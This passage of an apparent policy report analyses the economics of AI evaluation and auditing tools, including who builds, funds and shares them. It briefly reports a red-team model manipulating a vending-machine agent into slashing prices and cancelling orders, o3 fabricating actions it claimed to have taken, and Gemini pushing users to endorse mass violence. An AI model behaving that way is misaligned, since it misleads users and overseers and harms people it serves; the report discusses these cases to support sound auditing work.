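If one model in ten has a serious fault, the tool that finds 90% of faults instead of 80% makes one extra discovery per 100 models. If each discovery costs the developer $10 million in delays and bad publicity, the extra discoveries cost it an expected $100,000 per model. The developer also gains $10,000 per model by avoiding its own share of the harm. Its net saving therefore falls from $230,000 to $140,000 per model, or $2.24 million on 16 models, which is too little to justify building the tool, even though finding more faults makes the tool more valuable to the public.

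A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the tool private and fixing the faults before anyone hears of them. This still makes the developer's own models safer, but outsiders can't check the results and other companies' models don't benefit. Secrecy also denies competitors a saving, keeps test questions out of training data, and keeps tools for attacking models away from real attackers. The last two are good reasons for secrecy even when the developer has no faults to hide.

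Developers also have selfish reasons to publish. Outsiders are more likely to believe a result if they can rerun the test, and that credibility can be worth money. Brundage and colleagues point out that doubts about AI's trustworthiness can discourage people from using it even where it would be beneficial. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would also help insurers, who have no trusted outside basis for assessing catastrophic AI risks. If audited models were cheaper to insure, developers would have a financial reason to pay for audits. Publishing may also help with hiring, since many researchers want their work to be public and new hires who already use the tool need less training.

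Influence over standards is a more worrying motive. Whoever writes a widely used test chooses which faults it looks for and how much each one counts. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a company that can spend money to shift a benchmark towards its own strengths. The company gains more from doing so when more depends on the score and when the benchmark is easier to influence. It doesn't have to falsify anything, because leaving out an awkward topic has much the same effect. A developer can reduce the suspicion that it has this motive by handing the tool to another organisation, as Anthropic did when it handed Petri to Meridian Labs.

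Independent evaluators have mixed motives too, because rules that require more evaluations may bring them more work. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* suggests that evaluation companies should become ordinary for-profit suppliers of technical services, while government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the industry decide which evaluations to order.

### Paying auditors to invest in better methods

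Governments could pay auditors to develop better tools, but may be unable to tell a good audit from a bad one. In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) used game theory to find out which payments would work. Their model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that sets the payments and requires every company to have an auditor.

Each auditor first chooses whether to invest in high-quality methods. In the main results, a high-quality auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company but loses 1 unit of money for each company it audits, while a low-quality auditor catches nobody and breaks even. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding whether to do safety work. Skipping it gets a product to market faster but risks a disaster, and a company that gets caught has to slow down. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only when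 they face a high-quality auditor.

A flat payment doesn't change auditors' incentives, because both kinds of auditor receive it. Bova et al. compare two alternatives. One is a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. The other is a payment that every auditor receives but must return to the government if it misses an unsafe company. The table shows an auditor's profit per company when either payment is worth 1.2 units.

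| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Refundable payment, high quality | Refundable payment, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because good auditing deters companies from cutting corners, which leaves auditors with nobody to catch. Auditors then stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners. In the simulations, auditors and companies gradually copied their most successful peers, and in the long run no auditor under the bounty scheme invested in high-quality methods.

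The refundable payment rewards auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for catching it. When companies are safe only with a good auditor, investing is worthwhile if

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

where g is the payment, r_l and r_h are the profits of low- and high-quality auditors without it, and p_l is the chance that a low-quality auditor catches an unsafe company. If better methods cost an extra $100,000 per company and low-quality auditors catch nobody, the payment has to exceed $100,000. If low-quality auditors catch half of the unsafe companies, it has to exceed $133,000, because they keep the money more often.

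Even this scheme doesn't persuade every auditor to do high-quality work. Once companies are safe regardless of who audits them, a low-quality auditor earns 1.2 units and a high-quality one earns 0.2, so auditors become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. Larger payments reduce this problem, but they also encourage auditors to slow companies down when the risks are too low to justify it. Adding bounties weakens the scheme, which still works if they make up 10% of the payments but fails at 20%.

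Bova et al. warn that reputation can act as a hidden bounty. If auditors win work by being known for catching unsafe companies, they have little reason to invest in methods that mainly deter unsafe behavior. A company's own bug bounty differs because the company chooses to run it and normally faces no punishment for what people find.

The model's biggest practical weakness is that it relies on the government discovering what the auditors missed. That is feasible after a public disaster, but much harder if an AI system has been subtly deceiving its users. The effect is also weaker with about ten AI companies than with 50, and the number at the frontier looks closer to ten. The model ignores the possibility that companies reward auditors for favourable findings, and it assumes that auditors will take part even though one missed fault could cost them their income.

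If auditors could share a tool instead of each paying for its own methods, the extra cost of a good audit would fall and a smaller payment would cover it. But each auditor might wait for another to build the tool.

### Should the public pay for benchmarks?

Esposito and Zhang argue that governments should fund AI benchmarks as a public good, as they fund measurement standards. Their reasoning begins with how test questions wear out. A question's power to distinguish between the best models is

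d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is its difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z is how far developers have been able to train for it, from 0 to 1. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. As c rises, only scarce experts can write questions hard enough to replace the old ones. A private producer pays these rising costs but receives only a fraction, α, of the benefit, so it spends less than would be best for society.

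In the worked example, each of the five developers with eight models would receive 20% of the total savings from a tool but would need about 33% to justify building it. When the developer with 16 models joins them, it receives only 29% but builds the tool anyway, because the total savings are larger. A low share for the builder (α) therefore doesn't always stop a tool from being built, though it does discourage spending on improvements.

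The argument is sound, but there is little evidence of how much it matters. Esposito and Zhang assume that α is below 1 and list its size as an open question. Their data come from more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium over pay in their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for people doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for people doing the easiest quarter. This suggests that the necessary skills are scarce, but it doesn't show that anyone is spending too little on benchmarks. micro1 also benefits commercially if people believe that expert judgement is scarce and valuable.

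Writing harder tests may not always require more experts. GPT-Red found successful attacks in far more scenarios than the human competitors did, so AI may make some replacement tests cheaper.

Like MLCommons, Esposito and Zhang favour keeping current questions secret and publishing the methods behind them. Secret questions are a club good, so their owner could charge developers to take the test, but charging everyone who relies on the published score is much harder. The case for public money is therefore strongest for tests whose results mainly help regulators, customers and the public, and weakest for tests that developers would buy anyway to improve their own products.

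## Which developers, auditors and companies build and pay for tools now?

Developers run most of the tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traces each to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran about 166, or roughly two per system card.

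The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is significantly more concentrated than expected by chance.

Funders' and evaluators' disclosures show the same overlap. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for coordinating Inspect Evals' volunteers and also funds AVERI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists another $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, built a benchmark with METR in which agents have to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. The investor Geoff Ralston has funded both METR and AVERI. If one or two large donors changed their priorities, several evaluators could lose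 funding at the same time.

The 68% figure depends on what evaluators and funders disclose, and it counts a quick benchmark the same as a three-week investigation. It also classifies tests by who ran them, and a developer that runs somebody else's benchmark may be listed as the evaluator, so outsiders could have built more than 32% of the tests.

Third parties do more than developers to evaluate AI's social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 later sources, mostly from third parties, on seven topics including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Third parties covered bias and harmful content more rigorously, but only developers can say where their training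 data came from or what a model cost to train. In interviews, developers said they give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or meet a legal requirement.

### What developers build, publish and keep

Developers have a reason to pay for some auditing tools even if nobody outside the company reads the results. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red when it made a defender fail and the defenders when they resisted and still finished their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.3, which means that much of the spending also improves products it sells.

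OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company because it deliberately trained the model to attack and doesn't want those skills to reach real attackers. That is a good reason not to let people download GPT-Red, but OpenAI could still charge other companies to test their models with it while keeping it on its own computers. Few competitors would agree to this, because they would have to let OpenAI probe their models before release and see the weaknesses.

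Outsiders have benefited from GPT-Red when OpenAI chose to test their products. OpenAI used it against an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards are now in testing. GPT-Red worked on a product it wasn't built for, but only OpenAI can decide to use it on others.

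Anthropic published Petri rather than keeping it private, and later handed it to Meridian Labs. Publishing Petri carries less risk than publishing a model trained to attack, because Petri works with ordinary models as auditors. Google DeepMind published its Gemma Scope autoencoders for its open models, whose internals anyone can already examine. Developers seem most willing to publish general methods. They are more likely to keep private their trained attackers and the tests built from their own research, such as OpenAI's test based on 41 internal bugs.

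Developers also decide how much outside work to commission. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, writes that third-party assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims and complement its internal work "in appropriate contexts". Brundage and colleagues describe current participation in such assessments as voluntary and limited to a few developers. Most of the assessments measure what models can do, and few examine a company's security or governance. An auditor that builds a tool for those areas may therefore have no customer for it.

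### Three nonprofits with different rules

Around the end of 2025, Transluce earned about a fifth of its funding and raised the rest from donors. It hopes to turn the earned part into a sustainable business and use donations to fund public-interest work. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It received no money from AI developers themselves.

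Transluce's policy allows it to accept developers' money, including payment for evaluations, as long as it discloses this. So far it has not carried out a paid evaluation. It also accepts computing credits, and refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control.

More than 25 organisations have used Transluce's Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo Research and the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. Anthropic used Docent in its safety analysis of Claude 4 before releasing the model in 2025. Transluce received no revenue from developers that year, so Anthropic evidently used the tool without paying for it. This was a mild form of free-riding, since Anthropic's employees gave almost a third of Transluce's income from their own money.

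METR accepts no money from AI companies and says it can no longer accept donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual company employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR still uses a significant amount of free tokens from developers. An auditor without them would need to raise more money to do the same work.

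Donors provide most of METR's cash. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR. A small part of METR's income now comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a nonprofit database profile, gives METR's 2025 revenue as $13.6 million and its operating budget as $8.2 million. Those figures come from an AI-written summary, so they are only a rough guide.

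If METR had Transluce's mix of donors and refused the 38% that comes from employees, it would lose about $5 million of its $13.6 million revenue. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's hiring to some degree, especially as AI companies' pay rises.

METR doesn't publish how it divides its spending between tools and individual audits, but it produces both. From March to June 2026, METR published its risk report on four companies, a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and reviews of developers' own risk assessments. It also released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, as open-source software for others to use, including at least one government unit. The risk report used four of METR's own benchmarks, so METR could assess several companies with the same tests.

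METR considers repeated assessments of a whole company much more promising for finding misalignment than testing each model at release. If other auditors agree, the break-even number should refer to assessments instead of models. A tool might then recover its cost with fewer developers, because each would need it several times a year.

AVERI mostly works on policies and standards for audits. Miles Brundage, who founded it after seven years at OpenAI, says it isn't interested in conducting audits itself, although it did test a Google model in the double-blind pilot. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million by January 2026. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that wants audits to check whether its customers meet its standards, and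 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though no executives.

AVERI's funding goal covers 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. That is well above the $150,000 to $300,000 assumed for a specialist, though it has to cover all of AVERI's operations. If specialists cost that much, hand audits are more expensive than estimated earlier. Building a tool would cost more too, so the break-even number might not change much.

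### Free work and paid work

FAR.AI, another nonprofit, normally charges developers for assessments, whereas METR and Transluce provide them for free. According to its *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where practical because it doesn't want to subsidise private companies. Nonprofits and public bodies get a discount.

FAR.AI has a point about the subsidy. In the worked example, ten free hand audits would cost donors $3 million, the same as building the tool and maintaining it for two years. Donors might reasonably prefer to pay for the tool and let developers pay to run it. But an auditor that depends on developers' fees may find it harder to criticise them, which is why METR prefers donations.

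Donors also pay for tests that a government needs. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force to evaluate manipulation by AI models for the EU AI Office. At the assumed rates, that would pay for one or two full-time specialists. Another Founders Pledge grant funds FAR.AI's evaluations for the same office. The tests are meant to help make the EU's AI Act enforceable. Without the donations, the regulator might have had no way to measure whether companies were following the rules.

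### Security companies buy the toolmakers

There is far more money in commercial AI security. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* explains that older security products couldn't recognise prompt injection, tampering with models or data leaks through AI systems. Large security companies didn't develop the technology themselves but bought start-ups that already had it. The prices and purposes in the table come from Forrester, and the dates from Security Careers Help's *The Great AI Security Gold Rush*.

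| Buyer | Company bought | Date | Price | What the buyer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | $650 million | A new AI security product |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | $180 million | Defences for models in use |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | About $300 million | Guardrails for language models and agents |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 | $260 million | Detection of attacks on AI, and responses to them |

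Other deals in 2025 included Snyk's purchase of Invariant Labs in June and Zscaler's purchase of SPLX in November. SecurityWeek counted 426 security deals that year, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* (Curry, 2026) reports that large security companies were still buying other companies in 2026.

These prices are weak evidence about the market for audits, because most of the buyers in the table wanted software that protects a system while people use it, for example by blocking a suspicious request. Such software doesn't have to establish whether the model underneath is honest. Cisco came closer to buying an auditing tool when it acquired Robust Intelligence, which validates models, for an estimated $500 million. Still, the price of Protect AI alone would fund Transluce's planned $11 million programme for 59 years.

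### What happened to Promptfoo

The acquisition that matters most for reusable auditing tools is OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced in 2026. Promptfoo makes an open-source program that tests and red-teams applications built on language models from many developers. OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, a platform on which businesses create and run AI agents. It also says more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo's tools.

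Both companies have promised to continue the open-source version. Promptfoo also says it will keep supporting a wide range of developers and models. A tool that worked well only with OpenAI's models would be much less useful for comparing them with others. TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* describes OpenAI's public commitments as limited but important for existing users.

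The code that Promptfoo has already published will remain available whatever OpenAI does, but how long it stays useful depends on upkeep. OpenAI could keep its promise and still put its best engineers on the paid version, in which case the open one would slowly become outdated. Outsiders could copy the code and maintain it themselves, but they would have to pay for the upkeep that Promptfoo used to fund.

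The purchase may also improve the tool. Promptfoo expects more resources and access to research on how models work below the level of the application, which an independent company could not easily get. For a business securing its own chatbot, those benefits could outweigh the tool's loss of independence. An auditor comparing OpenAI with its competitors has more reason to worry, because one of the companies being compared now controls the tool.

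### Contractors and accounting firms

Consultants and contractors test AI for businesses that use it. One is Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, says many evaluations concentrate on performance and leave out how often a model writes software with security holes, or how much its answers vary with the prompt. Curi notes that some evaluation methods began as ways to market new models, which may explain those gaps.

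Brundage told Kahn that large accounting and testing firms might also move into frontier audits, and suggested teams that combine people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity company, an AI safety nonprofit and a university. An accounting firm has a large staff and experience in checking claims, but it would still need an independent test for deception. It could use Petri or Docent, and would then also benefit from tools that donors and developers paid for.

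Hiring may be the harder problem. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills that the most demanding audit laws now under discussion would require. AI companies compete for the same people and can usually pay more. Such a shortage makes tools more attractive, because they let a small team cover more models, but it also makes expert follow-up more expensive.

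### What most customers want

The way companies sell these products fits Steinhardt's view that most customers want tests for toxic language, made-up facts and compliance. When OpenAI announced the Promptfoo deal, it said businesses need to test how their agents behave, find risks before deployment and keep clear records for oversight. A bank that launches a chatbot wants to know whether the chatbot will insult customers, invent an interest rate or reveal somebody's account details. It will also want to repeat the tests whenever it changes the chatbot.

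The number of buyers affects which tools get built, because a commercial supplier can spread a tool's fixed cost over all of them. Suppose two tools each cost $3 million to build and maintain for two years. One checks chatbots for toxic language and has 500 business customers, so an average of $6,000 from each would cover the cost. The other tests whether frontier models deceive their developers. If only five developers want it, each has to pay $600,000. A supplier looking for a profit will build the first tool unless the five developers commit in advance to buying the second.

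Buyers can also judge a tool that flags offensive messages more easily than a test for deception. A bank's staff can read a sample of flagged messages and see whether they are offensive, but a customer who gets a clean result from a deception test can't easily tell whether the model is honest or the test is weak. Suppliers of careful tests may therefore struggle to charge more than suppliers of careless ones, which would give them less reason to invest in careful testing.

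Ordinary customers can still help pay for harder tests, because some of the software is the same. Bridgewater and METR can both use Docent to search transcripts, even if they are looking for different problems. Suppose business customers have already paid for general software that accounts for $1.5 million of the $2 million needed to build the tool in the worked example. The remaining cost of building the tool and maintaining it for two years is then $1.5 million instead of $3 million. The tool becomes cheaper than hand audits at the 7th model instead of the 14th, or at the 19th instead of the 38th if each model needs $150,000 of expert follow-up.

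A supplier's engineers could end up spending their time on whatever paying customers request. A better dashboard for compliance reports may bring in more revenue than a new test for sabotage. Transluce says it wants long-term donations so that it can put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflict with it. Such donations seem necessary for an organisation trying to serve both markets, but they mean Transluce would still have to raise funds even if it succeeded commercially.

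Demand for tests of deception will probably grow first where deception costs customers money. Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. A business that relies on an agent to run software tests or reconcile its accounts has an obvious reason to check for this. Few businesses have such a reason to pay for a test of whether a model would undermine its developer's monitoring, even though the damage could be much greater.

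Insurers, investors and legislators could create demand that ordinary customers don't. According to Irwin, a Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If five developers each had one model evaluated that often, auditors would carry out 15 evaluations a year. The original tool in the worked example needs seven a year to pay for itself without follow-up and 19 with it, so 15 would be enough only without follow-up. If business customers had already paid for the general software, ten a year would be enough even with follow-up.

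## What do governments and shared hubs contribute?

Unlike a developer, a government can justify paying for a tool by counting what the tool saves everyone, including organisations that contribute nothing. A hub can keep a tool or a collection of results in one place so that fewer people pay for the same work, even if the hub brings in no new money.

### Inspect as a public investment

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its harness for running tests, as open-source software in May 2024. J.J. Allaire, who led the project, described it in *Case Study* (2024) as technical infrastructure meant to encourage collaboration on AI safety testing, particularly in the public sector.

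Apollo Research had its own harness, which had run tens of thousands of test samples. After trying Inspect for three months, it dropped that harness and now builds all new evaluations on Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives avoiding duplicated effort as one reason. Apollo also wanted "features which would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure sandboxes, where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside. METR built its cloud platform on Inspect and contributes improvements back to it. Other governments also use Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to its code.

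Besides a harness, a testing team needs somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to track spending on developers' models, and computers large enough to host the biggest open models. According to AISI, every team that attempts serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch. AISI has therefore published a playbook describing its own set-up, with code where possible, for others to copy in whole or in part.

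AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but gives no separate cost for Inspect. If ten engineers work on it full time, they put in 120 person-months a year. Twenty organisations would together save that much labour if adopting Inspect spared each of them six person-months of work on its own harness. Inspect may well have more than 20 adopters, although many of its users would never have built a harness themselves.

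AISI's annual budget is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, more than six times METR's reported revenue for 2025. AISI also has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. The UK government has allocated AISI £240 million for the four years from 2026/27, or £60 million a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. If AISI spends that over the same four years, its budget will rise by half.

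The outlook was worse a few months earlier, when Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) warned that political support for AISI had weakened and that a government could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for polling and publicity to defend the UK's AI safety work.

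If AISI's budget were cut, METR, Apollo and others could keep using Inspect and share the repair work, though each would have some reason to wait for the others to do it. AISI's tests of unreleased models would be harder to replace, because they depend on its staff and on developers' willingness to give it access.

AISI also takes some money from companies whose models it tests. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI is giving £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI runs. That is less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget, and it pays for research rather than tests of OpenAI's models. Such gifts would be more worrying if AISI came to rely on them after a budget cut.

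### NIST's tests on hidden data

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes two ways to take part. Researchers can contribute a dataset with a task, and NIST will run leading models on it and send the researchers the comparison. Developers can submit a model to see how it compares with others across the whole collection of datasets.

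PYMNTS does not report a budget for the programme. Researchers bear part of the cost, since they supply the data and receive test results instead of money. This could suit a university lab that has good data but can't afford to run a dozen models. Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the terms, and the results are public.

The programme is starting with models that process images as well as text, in three subjects: quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. NIST warns against assuming that a model's results on these few datasets predict how it will perform elsewhere, and says that publishing a result doesn't mean the government endorses the model. None of the three subjects concerns whether a model deceives people. An executive order of June 2026 covers tests of hacking ability and directs the US government to evaluate frontier models before release, with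 up to 30 days of early access.

A budget cut would harm NIST's dataset collection more than it would harm Inspect. Anyone can run Inspect without AISI, but NIST has to keep the datasets hidden and run the models itself. If NIST stopped, nobody else could repeat the tests unless the researchers took their data to another organisation. NIST could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance who would take over the collection.

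### Evaluations for the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office gained binding powers over frontier AI in August 2026 and buys some of the expertise it needs. It has a contract with METR and a consortium on manipulation, for which FAR.AI is developing tests. Founders Pledge publishes its own grants for this work but not the value of the Office's contracts. It gave FAR.AI $500,000. Including its grant to Apart Research, private donors have put at least $700,000 into tests for a public regulator.

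In earlier tests of this kind, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

The Office can use the new tests to check whether developers are following the rules, and developers can use the findings to fix their models. Other auditors benefit only if someone publishes the tests. If the Office or its donors cut their spending, the Office would keep its legal powers but would have to rely more on evidence from the developers it regulates. The contracts could give the Office a working copy of each test and the right to rerun it, so that a cut would stop new tests but the Office could still run the old ones.

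### Who should develop which test?

Governments can't build every test, and some tests would be worse if governments built them. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) compare four options. A government institute can develop a test itself, develop it with contractors, fund a third party to develop it independently, or leave it to the AI company.

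The memo's method is to identify who could develop the test, given the expertise, secret information, access to models and money it requires, and then choose among them. The fastest developer may be best if the danger is close and no good test exists. Independence matters more if a failure would mainly hurt outsiders. An organisation with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if others could easily tell that its test didn't work.

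The memo applies these criteria to a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. For contrast, this report also applies them to a new case, a public test of sycophancy, and gives the answers in the table.

| Criterion | Classified weapons test | Public sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Rare, and partly inside government | Fairly common |
| Secret information | Probably needed | Not needed |
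| Urgency | High if models are close to giving useful help | Lower, because tests already exist |
| Harm to outsiders | Potentially enormous | Usually smaller, but serious for some vulnerable users |
| Access to the model | Extensive, possibly including its internals | Ordinary conversation |
| Cost | High | Low |
| Ease of checking the test | Hard, because few people may see it | Easy, because anyone can rerun it and read the answers |
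| Best developer | Government institute | Independent group with a grant |

For the weapons test, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that government institutes do the work in-house, though fewer people can then use the result. An open test can spread its fixed cost over every developer and auditor in the world, while a classified one may run only on the models that one government examines. They suggest that institutes in countries with frontier developers could build and run critical tests for other countries' institutes, which would spread the cost while keeping the sensitive details secret.

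The sycophancy test does not need a government laboratory. A university or nonprofit could write and publish new scenarios for Petri, which already scores sycophancy. Developers have a conflict of interest, because some users enjoy flattery and may come back for more. But outsiders can check a developer's results cheaply, so developers could run the test themselves while someone else reruns a sample of it.

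Some weapons tests don't have to be secret. Thurnherr and colleagues also consider whether a model could help a would-be attacker by explaining information that is already public. Researchers could measure this by giving volunteers a related task, with and without the model, and comparing their results. Few people have the right expertise, but the work probably doesn't require classified material. The memo recommends funding several third parties, and possibly requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

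The criteria are sensible but unweighted, so two officials could use them and reach different answers. The memo acknowledges that they aren't a detailed algorithm. Its authors include people from Apollo Research, SecureBio and AISI, all of which could gain work or money from its recommendations. It also warns that public spending cuts could make government institutes a "single point of failure", so it favours a market with several funders. That risk is a good reason to pay outside groups even when an institute could do the job a little more cheaply.

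### Meridian Labs and the transfer of Petri

Allaire had worked on open-source software for years before Inspect. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, says that Allaire founded RStudio, the company behind widely used data-science tools, and built Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI. Allaire then founded Meridian Labs, which maintains Inspect and the transcript-analysis tool Scout. AISI still publishes Inspect's documentation, which lists test sets packaged by Meridian Labs.

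In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs. It said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI developer, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. Anthropic had earlier given the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, to the Linux Foundation for similar reasons. The move also made Petri part of a set of tools, with Inspect and Scout, that developers, researchers and governments can all use.

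The transfer removes an obvious objection to Petri, that Anthropic controlled the test on which its own model had come first. But Petri still depends on developers, because it needs AI models to act as auditor and judge, and the strongest ones belong to the companies whose products it tests. Its independence also depends on who funds Meridian Labs and who can replace the lab's leaders, and Anthropic's announcement covers neither.

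Anthropic also did not announce any money for Petri's upkeep. If upkeep costs $500,000 a year, as in the worked example, Meridian Labs has to raise the equivalent of about two or three specialists' pay before it can improve anything. Anthropic and AISI both rely on Petri and would have good reason to help if it broke. But Petri would look less neutral if Anthropic paid most of the bill, and it would depend on the British government's budget if AISI did, so several medium-sized funders would be safer than one large one.

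Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, shows that a busy open project can run short of time even when people offer to help. Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that maintains the collection, now accepts code only from contributors it has approved (Generality Labs, *Inspect Evals*). Other users can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them. Researchers with a new test can keep the code themselves and add a link to a public register. This saves the maintainers work but leaves each test's upkeep to its author, and some authors will presumably move on to other things.

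Putting Inspect, Scout and Petri under one organisation also creates a risk. If Meridian Labs ran out of money, all three tools could lose maintainers at the same time.

### Paying four times for the same test

Sharing a tool still leaves each user to pay for running it. Hugging Face describes a developer that pays for a full set of agent tests, an academic group that pays to reproduce some of them, an auditor that pays for the versions it cares about, and a journalist who pays to check the leaderboard. They often repeat work because the earlier results appear only as a single score in a table or PDF, without the answers behind it.

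The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 to run, and an independent reproduction with 242 agent runs cost $46,000. If four parties each ran the full set at the $40,000 cost, they would spend $160,000. If the first published everything and the other three each repeated a random tenth as a check, they would spend $52,000. Some repetition is worth paying for, because an audit that only copies a developer's result adds no new evidence.

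Hugging Face also argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening tests combined. That is hard to reconcile with its own figures, because using each result twice halves the cost, while the best method of shortening agent tests reduces it by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Reuse does, however, work for tests that nobody knows how to shorten, and it keeps the unusual questions that an auditor may need.

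Public records suggest that duplication may be less common than the story implies. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations. Duplicate evaluations could be unpublished or concentrated on a few popular models. Both seem likely, but nobody has measured how much the field spends on repeats.

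### How Every Eval Ever works

Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database for test results. It belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face and two other organisations, so Hugging Face has an interest in the argument for reuse. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) explain that each record covers one run of an evaluation. It includes who ran the test, whether they also developed the model, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. A second file can hold every question and answer, including the steps an agent took.

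The project provides software that converts records from Inspect and two other popular harnesses, because most researchers wouldn't retype old results into a new format. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted the format, according to Founders Pledge, which gave the coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard.

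Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They call this estimate conservative because it leaves out agent tests, repeated runs, failed attempts and human labelling. But the cost of replacing the database isn't the same as the money it saves. A result saves money only when somebody would otherwise have run the test again, and many of the 22,235 models are probably of little interest to anyone now.

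Auditors would save the most when comparing models. Running PaperBench on a new model and four older ones, at $9,500 per model, costs $47,500. If complete results for the older models already exist, the auditor pays only $9,500. The new model still has to be run because nobody has tested it yet, so the database is more useful for putting a finding in context than for producing one.

### When a reused result can't be trusted

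The same test can give very different scores. The model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, the exam-style test, in one report and 48.8 in another, because the testers used different harnesses. Even the name of a measure can mislead. Perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text, is

PPL = exp(L / N)

where L is the model's total error and N is the length of the text. Some software counts N in tokens and some in words. On the same text, with the same total error, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 by the first method and 8.79 by the second. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that one of two identical models was much worse.

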